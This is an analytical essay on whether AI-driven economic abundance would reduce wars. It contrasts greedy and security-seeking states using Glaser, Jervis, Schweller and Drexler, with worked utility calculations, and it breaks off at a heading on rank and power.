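# Greedy and security-seeking states: which motives for conflict could AI abundance satisfy?

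## What separates a greedy state from one that only wants to be safe?

In the study of international politics, a greedy state is one that will accept losses or run risks to gain territory, wealth, influence or prestige beyond what its safety requires. A security seeker is a state that would accept the present distribution of territory and influence if it were sure of being safe. "Greedy" carries no moral judgment here, so a state that fights to recover a province where its own countrymen live counts as greedy if it would be just as safe without the province. The political scientist Charles Glaser chose the term in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) because states expand out of both greed and insecurity, and words like "expansionist" and "aggressive" don't distinguish between the two.

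Some writers, including the engineer Eric Drexler, have recently argued that advanced AI could make the world's total resources hundreds or thousands of times larger (AI abundance), leaving states with much less to fight over. How much conflict this abundance could end depends on whether the conflict comes from greed or from a desire for safety, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside.

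### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States live under anarchy, in the sense that no authority above them can enforce their agreements or stop one from attacking another. A government that fears its neighbour has no police to call, so it can arm, look for allies or hope it isn't attacked.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows how even states that are content with what they have can threaten one another. A householder can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without worrying anyone but criminals. States have few measures of that kind, so they face a security dilemma, in which much of what makes one state safer makes another less safe, whether or not anybody intends it.

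Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have ten army divisions each, and an invader needs 1.5 times as many divisions as the defender. Neither state can invade, and neither wants to. A's government then starts to worry about who might rule B in ten years, so it raises five more divisions as a reserve. A now has fifteen divisions, exactly enough to invade B. B can't easily tell a reserve from an invasion force, so it raises five more divisions too. Both states have spent money on new divisions, and the ratio is back to one to one.

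Glaser noticed a gap in Jervis's account. B's response explains why A loses the advantage it had just gained, but not why A ends up less safe than it was at the start, rather than having merely wasted its effort. One possible cause is a change in B's opinion of A. If B comes to think A is greedier than B had supposed, B has a reason to go past fifteen divisions and to view whatever A does next with more suspicion.

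During the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told his king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that the Royal Navy could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whatever purpose the Admiralty had built its ships for.

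Fear can lead a state to take land as well as build ships. A government may want a buffer on its border, then want to protect the buffer. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that each time he returned to the subject, about every five years, he found a new sphere that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further from India. So expansion does not by itself show that a state was greedy.

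### Glaser's three variables

Glaser later built these pieces into a general theory of what a state ought to do. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), he argues that a state's best strategy depends on its own motives, its material situation, and its information about its rival's motives. He treats each state as a single rational actor. In a 2011 summary for his university's magazine, *GW Research*, he grants that this assumption is clearly not accurate, but he keeps it because it isolates the pressure that the international setting puts on any government.

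For simplicity, a state's motive is either greed or a wish for security alone. Its material situation includes its power, meaning the resources from which it can build armed forces, and the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Oceans and nuclear weapons both favour the defender, so a poorer state may be safe from a much richer one. A state's information about its rival's type (the game theorist's word for a player's hidden preferences) is usually incomplete, but the state seldom knows nothing. Glaser's example is that the United States worries far more about the prospect of an Iranian bomb than about Britain's long-standing arsenal.

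A state's best course depends on its motives, its material situation and what it believes about its rival. A security seeker that has nuclear weapons, lies behind an ocean and thinks its rival is probably harmless can hold back on arms at little risk. If the rival holds back too, each learns something about the other. If the same state, with the same motives, sat on an open plain beside a rival that was probably greedy, its best course might be to arm as fast as it could, or even to fight. Glaser therefore does not treat every arms race as a mistake, since not racing can be even more dangerous. He does count three as mistakes: Germany's naval race against Britain, Japan's against the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

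Rosato (2026) disputes that conditions vary this much. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. This conclusion is about as pessimistic as that of offensive realism, John Mearsheimer's theory that uncertainty about intentions drives all great powers to seek as much power as they can. It implies that a rival's motives have little effect on how it behaves, whereas Glaser thinks they matter a good deal, because a security seeker with good information and defensible borders can safely stop competing.

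### What each type prefers

The types can be defined more exactly by how they rank outcomes. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and arming, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how each type ranks them, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker (stag hunt) | Greedy state (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 1 | 2 |
| It arms while its rival shows restraint | 2 | 1 |
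| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It shows restraint while its rival arms | 4 | 4 |

The two kinds of state differ only in how they rank their top two outcomes. A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival, and a greedy state prefers the reverse. Both rank being exploited last, so both would rather join an arms race than hold back while a rival arms.

Each column represents a well-known game. The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's in which a group of hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers venison to rabbit, but one who runs after a passing rabbit will at least eat, and he leaves the others with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does.

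In the stag hunt, each state does best by matching what the other does. Two security seekers can therefore end up both showing restraint or both arming, depending on what each expects of the other. Jervis lists several doubts that might spoil a hunt: another man might not understand the situation, might not be able to resist a rabbit, or might suspect a third man of being unreliable. Anyone who voices such a suspicion makes the others more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too. Need also makes the hunt more likely to fail, because a man who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to take the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions.

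In the prisoner's dilemma, arming is each state's best choice whatever the other does, so two rational greedy states that play only once will both arm, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. They may still cooperate if the game repeats indefinitely because, as Jervis points out, each then has an interest in giving up the power to cheat, provided that the other does too.

When a security seeker meets a rival of unknown type, it has to guess whether the rival is greedy or also a security seeker. Cooperating is worth the risk only if the probability that the rival is a security seeker is high enough, and the lowest such probability is called the trust threshold.

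Governments do sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain a considerable *offensive* one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum concluded in favour of building. As Jervis observes, it never mentioned the case in which neither side builds, which is the top row of the table, and so the one outcome that two security seekers would like best did not enter the calculation. (It is also telling that the same railway is defensive when British and offensive when Russian.)

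How a security seeker ranks outcomes can depend on the kind of state it faces. Glaser notes that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival would value expansion if more land or a weaker rival would make it safer, and would then have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of his game-theorist colleagues object that payoffs should not vary with the opponent's type, and he concedes that a proper treatment needs a game of several rounds. Either way, a frightened state and a greedy one may do exactly the same things, and the difference shows only in what they would do if they were safe.

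The other complication is that a state can be both greedy and insecure. Glaser crosses the two motives to get four types of state: greedy, insecure, both, or neither. A state with both motives has the ranking in the greedy column, but especially wants to avoid the outcome in the bottom row.

### Firmness and concessions

Greedy and security-seeking states call for opposite policies. Jervis made this point in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by contrasting two accounts of how wars begin, the spiral model and the deterrence model. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models trace war to a government that adopts a policy in the false expectation that the other side will comply, but they differ on what mistake the government makes.

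In the spiral model, a government mistakes a frightened rival for a greedy one, so it stands firm, builds up its forces and issues threats. The rival, which had no plans to attack anyone, feels threatened and arms, and the government takes this as proof that it was right. In the deterrence model, a government mistakes a greedy rival for one that a few concessions will satisfy. The rival concludes that the defenders lack strength or nerve, and keeps pushing until it provokes a war it did not expect. The reading notes on adambrown.info for *War and Misperception*, a later Jervis essay, pair the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

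The table of preferences explains why firmness and concessions affect the two kinds of state in opposite ways. A greedy state most wants to exploit its rival, but if the defender is well armed and plainly willing to fight, exploitation is no longer worth attempting, and the state's next preference is mutual restraint. A security seeker never wanted exploitation, so firmness denies it nothing it wanted and brings it closer to the outcome it dreads, being unarmed beside an armed rival. Concessions ease a security seeker's fear and so remove its reason to arm, but they encourage a greedy state to seek more.

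Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) applies this distinction to China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard prescription is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and try to weaken them economically and politically. If they are insecure, "the solution is not so simple", because the same measures worsen the security dilemma. A state that is both greedy and insecure is harder still to deal with. Glaser argues that unilateral concessions are always a mistake against a state that is greedy and secure. Against one that is greedy and insecure, restraint might still work, since the benefit of reducing its fear could outweigh the loss of the defender's strength. Determining which effect is larger requires a detailed model and fairly specific assumptions.

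Rational states can fall into a spiral. Jervis had suggested that states often cannot read motives from armaments and therefore assume the worst. Glaser thinks this is bad logic, because a build-up that is equally consistent with fear and with greed should not change the observer's estimate. He instead explains how rational states can spiral with an argument from Andrew Kydd, who analysed the spiral model with game theory in 1997. In the example of A and B, B knows that it is harmless and thinks there is some chance that A knows this too. If A does know, then fear cannot explain A's five new divisions, which leaves greed. So B should raise its estimate of A's greed at least a little, and A can reason the same way about B's new divisions. Suspicion can therefore grow on both sides without anyone being certain or making a mistake. Spirals can also occur when governments know the effect of their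 measures. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses "spiral" for any self-feeding conflict, and the kind that he traces to the security dilemma begins with steps that a state takes deliberately for its own protection.

The number and type of a state's weapons are weak evidence of whether it is greedy or only wants to be safe. A state that only wants security might buy offensive weapons because attack has a great advantage over defence, it has promised to protect a distant ally, it may need to retake ground lost at the start of a war, or the threat of a counter-attack deters attack.

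This is why people who share the same values can disagree sharply about a rival. During the Cold War, American hawks thought the Soviet Union was highly revisionist, meaning bent on changing the existing order, and wanted competitive military policies, while doves thought it was largely insecure and wanted policies that would reassure it. Glaser sees a similar argument about China.

### Schweller's objection

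Randall Schweller, another American political scientist, thinks this whole approach puts too much weight on states motivated by fear. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argues that modern realism has a "status-quo bias" because it views the world only from the perspective of a satisfied state. He mainly criticizes Stephen Walt, who explains alliances as responses to threats, but he also criticizes Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) holds that the first concern of states is to maintain their positions in the system. Schweller thinks this is true only of satisfied states. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau and E. H. Carr had distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied states, but modern realists dropped the distinction.

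Without it, he argues, the theory cannot explain why states would begin to arm or form alliances. Satisfied states do so mostly in response to a threat, and if every state wanted only to be safe, it is hard to see what any of them would fear. In a 1996 article he also argued that where a greedy state does exist there is no security dilemma, because its neighbours are right to be afraid.

His historical examples support the claim that greed is a real motive. In 1508 France, Spain and Austria allied to divide Venice's territories. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for spoils rather than because of the threat from Germany. Hungary received a strip of Slovakia and then the rest of Ruthenia with Hitler's help, and early in 1939 it joined the Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations.

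Schweller sorts states more finely than "greedy" and "security-seeking" allow. Let *x* be how much a state will sacrifice to extend what it has, and *y* how much it will sacrifice to defend it. The state's interest is then *x* − *y*, which ranges from complete satisfaction to insatiable appetite. Lions will sacrifice a lot to keep what they have but little to add to it. Lambs will sacrifice little for either, and his examples from the 1930s include Czechoslovakia, Austria and, more surprisingly, France. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have and even more to extend it, but they dislike risk and so follow stronger powers, as Mussolini's Italy did. Wolves value what they covet far more than what they own and will risk their own survival for it. His examples include Napoleon and Hitler.

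Schweller's animal categories are more useful than his formula, because a lamb with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 has the same score as a state with *x* = 8 and *y* = 9, though the second would be a much more alarming neighbour. His line between status quo and revisionist powers also differs from the line between security and greed. A status quo power may wish for more than it has, so long as it does not use force to get it. A revisionist power is one that stands to gain more from expanding beyond its security needs than it would lose through the costs of war. A state can thus have greedy wishes and still be a status quo power because the costs of war are too high, while a security seeker may want to change the status quo to get a safer border.

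Glaser replies that uncertainty about motives, together with the security dilemma, is enough for the theory to work without actual predators. A and B were both harmless, but each had reason to fear the other because it could not be sure of the other's motives. The dilemma remains when one state is greedy, since that state may also be insecure, and measures against it can then make it more dangerous. Glaser adds that a state that wants only security might still attack to become safer. A rival therefore escapes the dilemma only if it knows both that the state seeks only security and that the state does not fear it.

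Schweller and Glaser disagree less than their exchange suggests. Schweller holds that great powers stop balancing against each other and act in concert, as they did for some decades after 1815, when they "are all known to accept the status quo". By writing "known", he concedes most of Glaser's point. He expected another such concert in the 1990s, which looks optimistic now. But Schweller is right that suspicion is reasonable because some states have been greedy, and Glaser's reply does not refute this. If no state had ever been greedy, B would have had no reason to read greed into five divisions.

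AI abundance offers a greedy state, or at least one that covets wealth, more of what it wants. A security seeker already prefers mutual restraint to anything it could take from its neighbour, but it lacks confidence that the neighbour feels the same, and greater wealth doesn't supply that confidence. If A and B both became a thousand times richer, B's planners would still worry about A's army, and A could more easily afford a larger one.

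## Why would abundance make a greedy state less willing to fight?

A greedy state would rather exploit a restrained rival than join it in restraint, and growing richer doesn't necessarily reverse that preference. But wealth could make the preference not worth acting on. If half of an enormous total is nearly as good to the state as nine-tenths, and it might lose its half by fighting for more, then even a state that wants everything has a reason to settle.

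Eric Drexler set out this reasoning in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again, with more qualifications, in a 2024 essay of the same title. He formed the word "Paretotopian" from "utopia" and "Pareto", the economists' term for a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian outcome is a reachable future in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off.

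### Three sizes of pie

Drexler starts with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed. He then enlarges the stock by half, and after that by a factor of a thousand, and looks at how a very greedy division would leave the other party. The table gives the numbers for two states, A and B, that hold 0.5 each today. (These figures, like all the calculations that follow, are illustrations and not estimates for any real state.)

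| Total resources | Each state's share if they split equally | A's holding if it takes 90% | What B has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 100 |

When the pie grows by half, to 1.5, both states can gain, but B still loses badly if A takes 90%, falling from 0.5 to 0.15. When the pie grows a thousandfold, the same 90% leaves B two hundred times richer than it is today. Drexler points out in the talk that the larger pie reverses which kind of greed is worse for B. If A takes all the growth, B keeps its original 0.5 in either case. That is more than the 0.15 B gets when A takes 90% of a pie of 1.5, but far less than the 100 it gets when A takes 90% of a pie of 1,000.

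So far this explains why B might put up with a greedy A, but not why A would stop at half. For that, Drexler relies on diminishing marginal utility, which means that the more of a good someone has, the less extra satisfaction they get from a little more. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

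Finally, trying to take nearly everything provokes opposition that seeking a fair share does not, and Drexler thinks the possible losses, up to global destruction, could easily outweigh the small extra gain. In the talk, he says such a grab has negative risk-adjusted value, and he predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone expected great abundance.

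### Why growth alone does not shrink the prize

The argument's weak point is its use of logarithmic utility, under which a thousandfold boom doesn't change how much A gains from taking a larger share. With a pie of 1, moving from 50% to 90% raises A's utility by ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or ln(0.9/0.5), which is about 0.59. With a pie of 1,000, it raises A's utility by ln 900 − ln 500, which is also about 0.59. The size of the pie cancels out because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two shares, which is 1.8 in both cases.

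In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that under logarithmic utility the marginal utility of capturing a greater share of the gains diminishes. Taken literally, this is wrong. In a footnote to his more careful 2024 essay, he admits that the logarithmic model doesn't match how people choose. For someone living on $100,000 a year, the model gives equal value to doubling that income and to getting $200 million instead of an assured $100 million, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person judges it, and that a series of small decisions isn't the same as one decision about a transformative change.

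This is a reasonable point about people, but it amounts to replacing the logarithm with a curve that levels off faster when judged from today's holdings. It also makes the restraint temporary, because once a state has grown used to its holdings after the boom, it will judge the next division from that new starting point, and a rival's half will again seem worth having.

Drexler's argument can still work on a logarithmic scale, though for a different reason. The grab is worth 0.59 at any scale. For a state that gets an equal share, the boom itself is worth ln 1.5 = 0.41 with the smaller pie and ln 1,000 = 6.91 with the larger. So the grab is worth more than the modest boom and about a twelfth as much as the enormous one. This comparison matters only if grabbing puts the boom at risk.

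### What a failed grab would cost

Suppose A tries to seize 90% of the enlarged pie. If it succeeds, it gets that share, and if it fails, the war wrecks the boom and A is left with what it holds today. Measured from today's level, a peaceful equal split of the 1.5 pie is worth 0.41 to A, a successful grab 0.99 and a failed one zero. A does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning exceeds 0.41/0.99, or about 41%, so it should attack even at somewhat worse than even odds.

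With a pie of 1,000, the equal split is worth 6.91 and the successful grab 7.50, so A needs a chance of winning above 0.92 for fighting to be worthwhile. Most of the change comes early. The threshold is already 0.80 for a tenfold boom and 0.89 for a hundredfold one. Much of the excitement about abundance rests on the difference between hundreds and thousands, but that difference hardly matters here.

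A boom that would survive the war deters A less than one the war would destroy. Suppose the loser still gets 10% of the enlarged pie. Compared with an equal split, winning then adds 0.59 to A's utility and losing subtracts ln 5 = 1.61, whatever the size of the pie, so A should fight if its chance of winning is above 0.73. That threshold is the same for a pie of 1.5 and a pie of 1,000, although with a pie of 1,000 even the defeated state ends up two hundred times richer than today.

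Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, puts rough numbers on the choice. Each side gets 95 points from mutual cooperation, while under domination the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If fighting always ends in one side dominating the other, it beats cooperation only when the chance of winning is above 97.5%. Drexler says that informed and rational states with mutual confidence would choose to cooperate. His numbers don't quite support this, since a state that was certain it could dominate a cooperative rival would get 100 instead of 95. A state with these payoffs still prefers domination to cooperation, as a greedy state does, but only slightly, and it is held back by doubt about whether the attempt would succeed.

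Drexler (2025) argues separately, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, that no state can be justifiably confident of winning a race for advanced AI, because algorithms improve unpredictably, rivals work in secret, and military technology often performs unexpectedly in war. One of his examples is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. He grants that one side's lead might eventually become large enough to make the outcome clear. But if thresholds of 0.92 or 0.975 are about right, ordinary uncertainty is enough to keep a rational state from trying, though it would not be if the threshold were 0.41.

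The pace of growth matters as well as its final size. A thousandfold increase equals about seventeen successive increases of 50%. A government that looks only as far as the next increase faces the modest boom each time, with its threshold of 0.41. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, a 50% increase takes about twelve years and a thousandfold increase about two hundred. Few leaders plan two centuries ahead, so his argument applies only if AI compresses the whole change into a period that one government can foresee. He too says that the new element is the prospect of growth by several orders of magnitude within a single decision-maker's horizon.

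### Wants that level off faster

Economists often describe diminishing returns with a family of curves that differ only in their curvature, η. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) gives the formula u(*x*) = (*x*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where *x* is a holding measured in multiples of today's. When η is exactly 1, the logarithm replaces this formula. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. With η = 2, for example, u(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*, and the ceiling is 1.

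On this last curve, the benefit of taking a larger share depends heavily on the size of the pie. Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.296 to A's utility when the pie is 1.5 times its present size, but only 0.0004 when it is 1,000 times its present size. The first gain is equivalent to a 42% rise in the state's present holdings, and the second to a rise of 0.04%. A government that would not accept the deaths of a war now for 0.04% more national wealth should not accept them later for another 40% of a thousandfold pie.

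The table shows how the value of the same grab changes with the curvature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and existential risk from AI, uses these four curvature values to cover the plausible range.

| Curvature (η) | Value of the grab, pie of 1.5 | Value of the grab, pie of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 5.11 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.0004 |

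When curvature is below 1, growth makes greed more rewarding, by a factor of seven in the top row. The argument that abundance makes greedy states less willing to fight therefore depends on either a curvature above 1 or a boom that war would destroy.

The available estimates mostly support Drexler's view. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) used four methods, including one based on how income tax distributes sacrifice and another based on people's choices in insurance markets. Their central estimate of the elasticity was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* also favors a value above 1, because most estimates for individuals fall there.

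It is unclear how far these figures support the argument, because they come from people choosing among ordinary sums of money. Nobody has observed anyone choosing between five hundred and nine hundred times a normal income. Hammitt (2026) warns that there is no objective method for comparing levels of wellbeing between people, and that every way of estimating how the value of income changes requires strong assumptions. A state's desire for territory or influence may also follow a different pattern from a household's desire for income. Drexler expects certain desires to be fully satisfied and information goods, which many people can use at once, to become more important, but he calls the value that people place on power over others "problematic". Positional goods, such as rank, raise the same difficulty. In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, he adds that his small gap between 95 and 100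 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc."

Even if A's curve levels off steeply, a larger pie doesn't make A less willing to fight when everything at stake grows in proportion. Suppose again that the loser of a war still gets 10%. With η = 2, A needs a 90% chance of winning whichever pie is at stake, compared with 73% with a logarithm. Or suppose that A is sure to win and the war's only cost is some of its winnings. A would then do better with a peaceful half only if the war destroyed more than 44% of what it had won, whatever the curve or the size of the pie. Growth makes A less willing to fight when war has costs that growth doesn't make easier to bear, such as deaths or the loss of the boom itself. If defeat returns A to today's level, then with η = 2 the required chance of victory rises from 0.53 with the smaller pie to 0.9996 with the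 larger, so A could tolerate a risk of failure of only about 1 in 2,250.

The loss of life in war may weigh more heavily in a rich world. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that most people are risk-averse enough that, as they get richer, they spend a growing share of their wealth on avoiding catastrophic losses and living longer. They also cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely. However, that evidence comes from ordinary economic growth, and greedy leaders may not be as risk-averse as most people.

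### Whether war would forfeit the boom

Some wars would plainly disrupt an AI boom. Drexler describes a state that believes it is losing an AI race and sets off nuclear explosions at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would reach hundreds of kilometres, far inland, and destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, without directly killing anyone. A boom that depended on those data centres would at least be delayed. The state that starts such a conflict could end up near today's level or below it, in which case the threshold of 0.92 would be about right or too low.

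But a state might be able to take most of the pie without fighting for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on the ground. A country with a temporary lead could claim those resources first and come to dominate the others without military action or making them poorer in absolute terms. Their precedent is Russia, whose territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which still draws much of its power from that land. A country in this position would lose little if its grab failed, and if it succeeded, the resources it claimed would themselves produce the boom. Only its diminishing desire for more would then restrain it, and because it would risk so little, even a gain of 0.0004 would be worth having.

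### Whether leaders would believe in it beforehand

The calculation affects a government's behaviour only if the government makes it before the fight. Drexler writes that the prospect of abundance can reshape incentives if people understand it in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that decision-makers might care much more about enlarging the pie than about getting a marginally bigger slice "if they knew what was coming".

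The less likely a state's leaders think a boom is, the less it discourages them from fighting. In the earlier logarithmic case, where failure leaves A at today's level, suppose A's leaders expect either a thousandfold boom or none at all. If they are certain of the boom, they need a 92% chance of victory before fighting makes sense. They need 85% if they think the boom is as likely as not, and only 54% if they give it one chance in ten.

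In 2018 Drexler thought there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering would allow. He hoped analysts would have plans for cooperation ready when events gave governments "a hard shove". Some of that pressure has since come. According to an article in TIME, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects conflicts over scarce resources to dissipate once AI reaches general intelligence.

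However, a leader may take AI seriously without expecting to share its benefits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Drexler when they allow that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. They also quote President Trump's declaration of September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A slogan isn't a considered estimate of payoffs, but this one describes a contest with one winner and doesn't mention what the loser would get. A leader who saw AI that way could believe in the thousandfold boom and still conclude that he had better get all of it.

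Timing makes this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the proceeds, because a guaranteed 20% of the future is worth more than a 20% chance of the whole. This holds on the logarithmic scale. With a pie of 1,000, the guarantee is worth 5.99 to a state that holds 0.5 today, while the gamble is worth only 1.52, even if the loser keeps everything it now has. But they add that the winner will have no incentive to share once superintelligence exists. By then its chance of victory will have risen from 20% to near certainty, which is also above 0.92.

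## Which ambitions would survive abundance?

Calculating with a thousandfold pie means treating everything a state might want as a single stock that growth can enlarge and rivals can split. That describes oil revenue reasonably well, but it doesn't describe holy cities, because growth can't produce a second Jerusalem.

How far abundance can satisfy a greedy aim depends on whether production can supply more of what the state wants, whether the want levels off, and whether rivals can each be content with a share. The table gives rough judgments of six aims on these tests.

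| Aim | Can production supply more? | Does the want level off? | Can rivals divide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Land as a source of income | Not land, but other sources of income | Usually | Yes |
| A holy site or claimed homeland | No | Perhaps, once the state holds it | Sometimes |
| Rank and prestige | No | Not while a rival is close | Only if rivals care about different honours |
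| Power over others | No | Not reliably | Only at the expense of those ruled |
| Spreading an ideology | It supplies the means | Often not | Only if the creeds are compatible |

### Consumption, and land that pays

Abundance can most easily satisfy the desire for consumption, since industry can make more food, medicine and housing, and most people eventually have enough of each. But once people have everything machines can make, they start bidding for things machines can't make. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI pushes the cost of routine work towards zero, the relative price of status, artificial scarcity and human connection will rise, much as audiences already pay extra for live theatre because nobody can mass-produce it.

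Cheap goods don't always have this effect. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models when automation raises scarcity rents, the income people earn by owning something scarce. In the model, these rents rise only if automation still frees real resources after people respond to lower prices by buying more. Suppose AI cuts the price of a good by 90%. If people then buy five times as much, they spend half what they did before and can use the rest to bid up the price of land. If they buy ten times as much, they spend the same as before and have nothing left over. The result is theoretical and uses simulated numbers and a good deal of AI-assisted algebra, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a forecast.

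States value land partly for the income it yields, and abundance could do a lot to weaken that motive. In *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) argue that the less a state relies on land rents for its wealth, the less interest it has in controlling territory and the more it has in reaching distant markets.

*Why Land-Oriented Economies Still Fight for Territory* summarizes *Productive Pacifists* (2020), in which Markowitz, Mulesky, Graham and Fariss measured states' dependence on land rents over 200 years and compared it with their military competition over territory. Dependence on land predicted territorial competition across 160 regression models, in both democracies and autocracies. Markowitz and his colleagues think the falling share of land-dependent states could explain why large conquests became rarer. The models all use the same body of data,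 so they show that the result holds under different statistical choices, but not that land dependence caused the fighting. For example, a landowning elite might favour both farming and conquest.

According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, some states that depend on extracting resources still profit from taking territory by force. If that is right, the source of a state's income matters more than the amount. If the income from an AI boom came from software and factories, land would matter less. If automation instead raised the rents on ore, power-plant sites and other things in fixed supply, a very rich state could again have an economic motive for conquest.

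Productivity also changes how much output a country gives up to conquer another. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states with easily extractable wealth, and point to two opposing effects. As a country becomes more productive, it loses more output at home for each worker or machine it diverts to conquest, but it needs to divert fewer of them.

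Suppose that seizing an oil province takes 100 units of labour and machinery, each of which would earn 1 at home, and the province yields 120. The conqueror gains 20. If the home economy becomes ten times as productive, each unit would earn 10 at home. An army that also becomes ten times as productive needs only 10 units, so conquest still costs 100 and is still profitable. An army that becomes only five times as productive needs 20 units, which cost 200, so the conqueror loses money. An army that becomes twenty times as productive needs 5 units, and the cost falls to 50.

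So conquest becomes less profitable only if civilian productivity outruns military productivity. Holding down a hostile population has been expensive for rich countries partly because it takes many people, and AI that could do the work of soldiers and police would remove much of that expense. But a profit of 70 would matter little to a government whose economy had grown a thousandfold, unless it wanted the province for something other than income.

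### Places that nobody can manufacture

In the 1840s American expansionists demanded the Pacific coast up to latitude 54°40′, but in 1846 the United States and Britain settled on the 49th parallel. *Fifty-four Forty or Fight!* (Grossman 2003), named after the expansionists' slogan, models three ways such a dispute can end: an unfortified border, a fortified but peaceful border, and war. Oregon could be split because half of it was worth roughly half as much as the whole. A shrine may be harder to split, because half of it may be worth much less than half as much to a believer, and agreeing to a partition may itself seem a betrayal.

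Few places are strictly indivisible, since two states can share the administration of a site, take turns controlling it, or have one pay the other to give up its claim. Abundance seems to help with payment, because a richer state can offer more. But the payment has to be worth something to the seller, and the steeply diminishing returns to wealth that best support Drexler's argument imply that it soon won't be.

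On the steepest of the earlier curves (η = 2), utility never passes 1. Suppose B values a shrine at 0.05 on this scale, however rich it becomes. Today B would sell the shrine for about a 5% increase in its wealth. After B's wealth grows a thousandfold, its utility from wealth is 0.999, so even unlimited money could add only 0.001, and B won't sell at any price.

Now suppose A wants the shrine just as much. Today A would give up about 5% of its wealth to get it. After the boom A would give up 98%, and would still be almost twenty times richer than it is now. So the diminishing returns that make a larger share of wealth not worth fighting for also make a coveted place harder to buy and the economic damage of a war over it easier to accept. The deaths would still deter A, and the risk of losing everything might too.

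An ambition to regain a lost province would survive abundance only if people stayed attached to the place. Prosperity might make citizens care less about the province, or it might give them more time to care about it.

Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, makes a more general case that scarcity will outlast AI. He draws on the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods". Economists usually use the term for goods whose value lies in having more than others, but Tyssedal argues for returning to Hirsch's broader meaning of scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so. His university page lists pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status as examples. Under Hirsch's meaning, a quiet beach counts even if its owner doesn't care what anyone else has.

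In *The Mirage of Abundance*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, Tyssedal uses Hirsch's work on the limits to growth to reject the idea that powerful AI will create abundance and so help secure social harmony. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he holds that every earlier vision of abundance has been false too. He concludes that conflicts of interest and incentives to misuse AI will persist.

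Tyssedal writes about conflicts within societies. Two families who want the same flat will usually bid for it, because a court will evict whoever moves in by force. States that want the same valley have no such court, so scarcity that raises rents within a society could cause wars between them. But scarcity alone doesn't make states fight, since many countries would like more coastline and few plan to seize any.

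### Rank, and power over others

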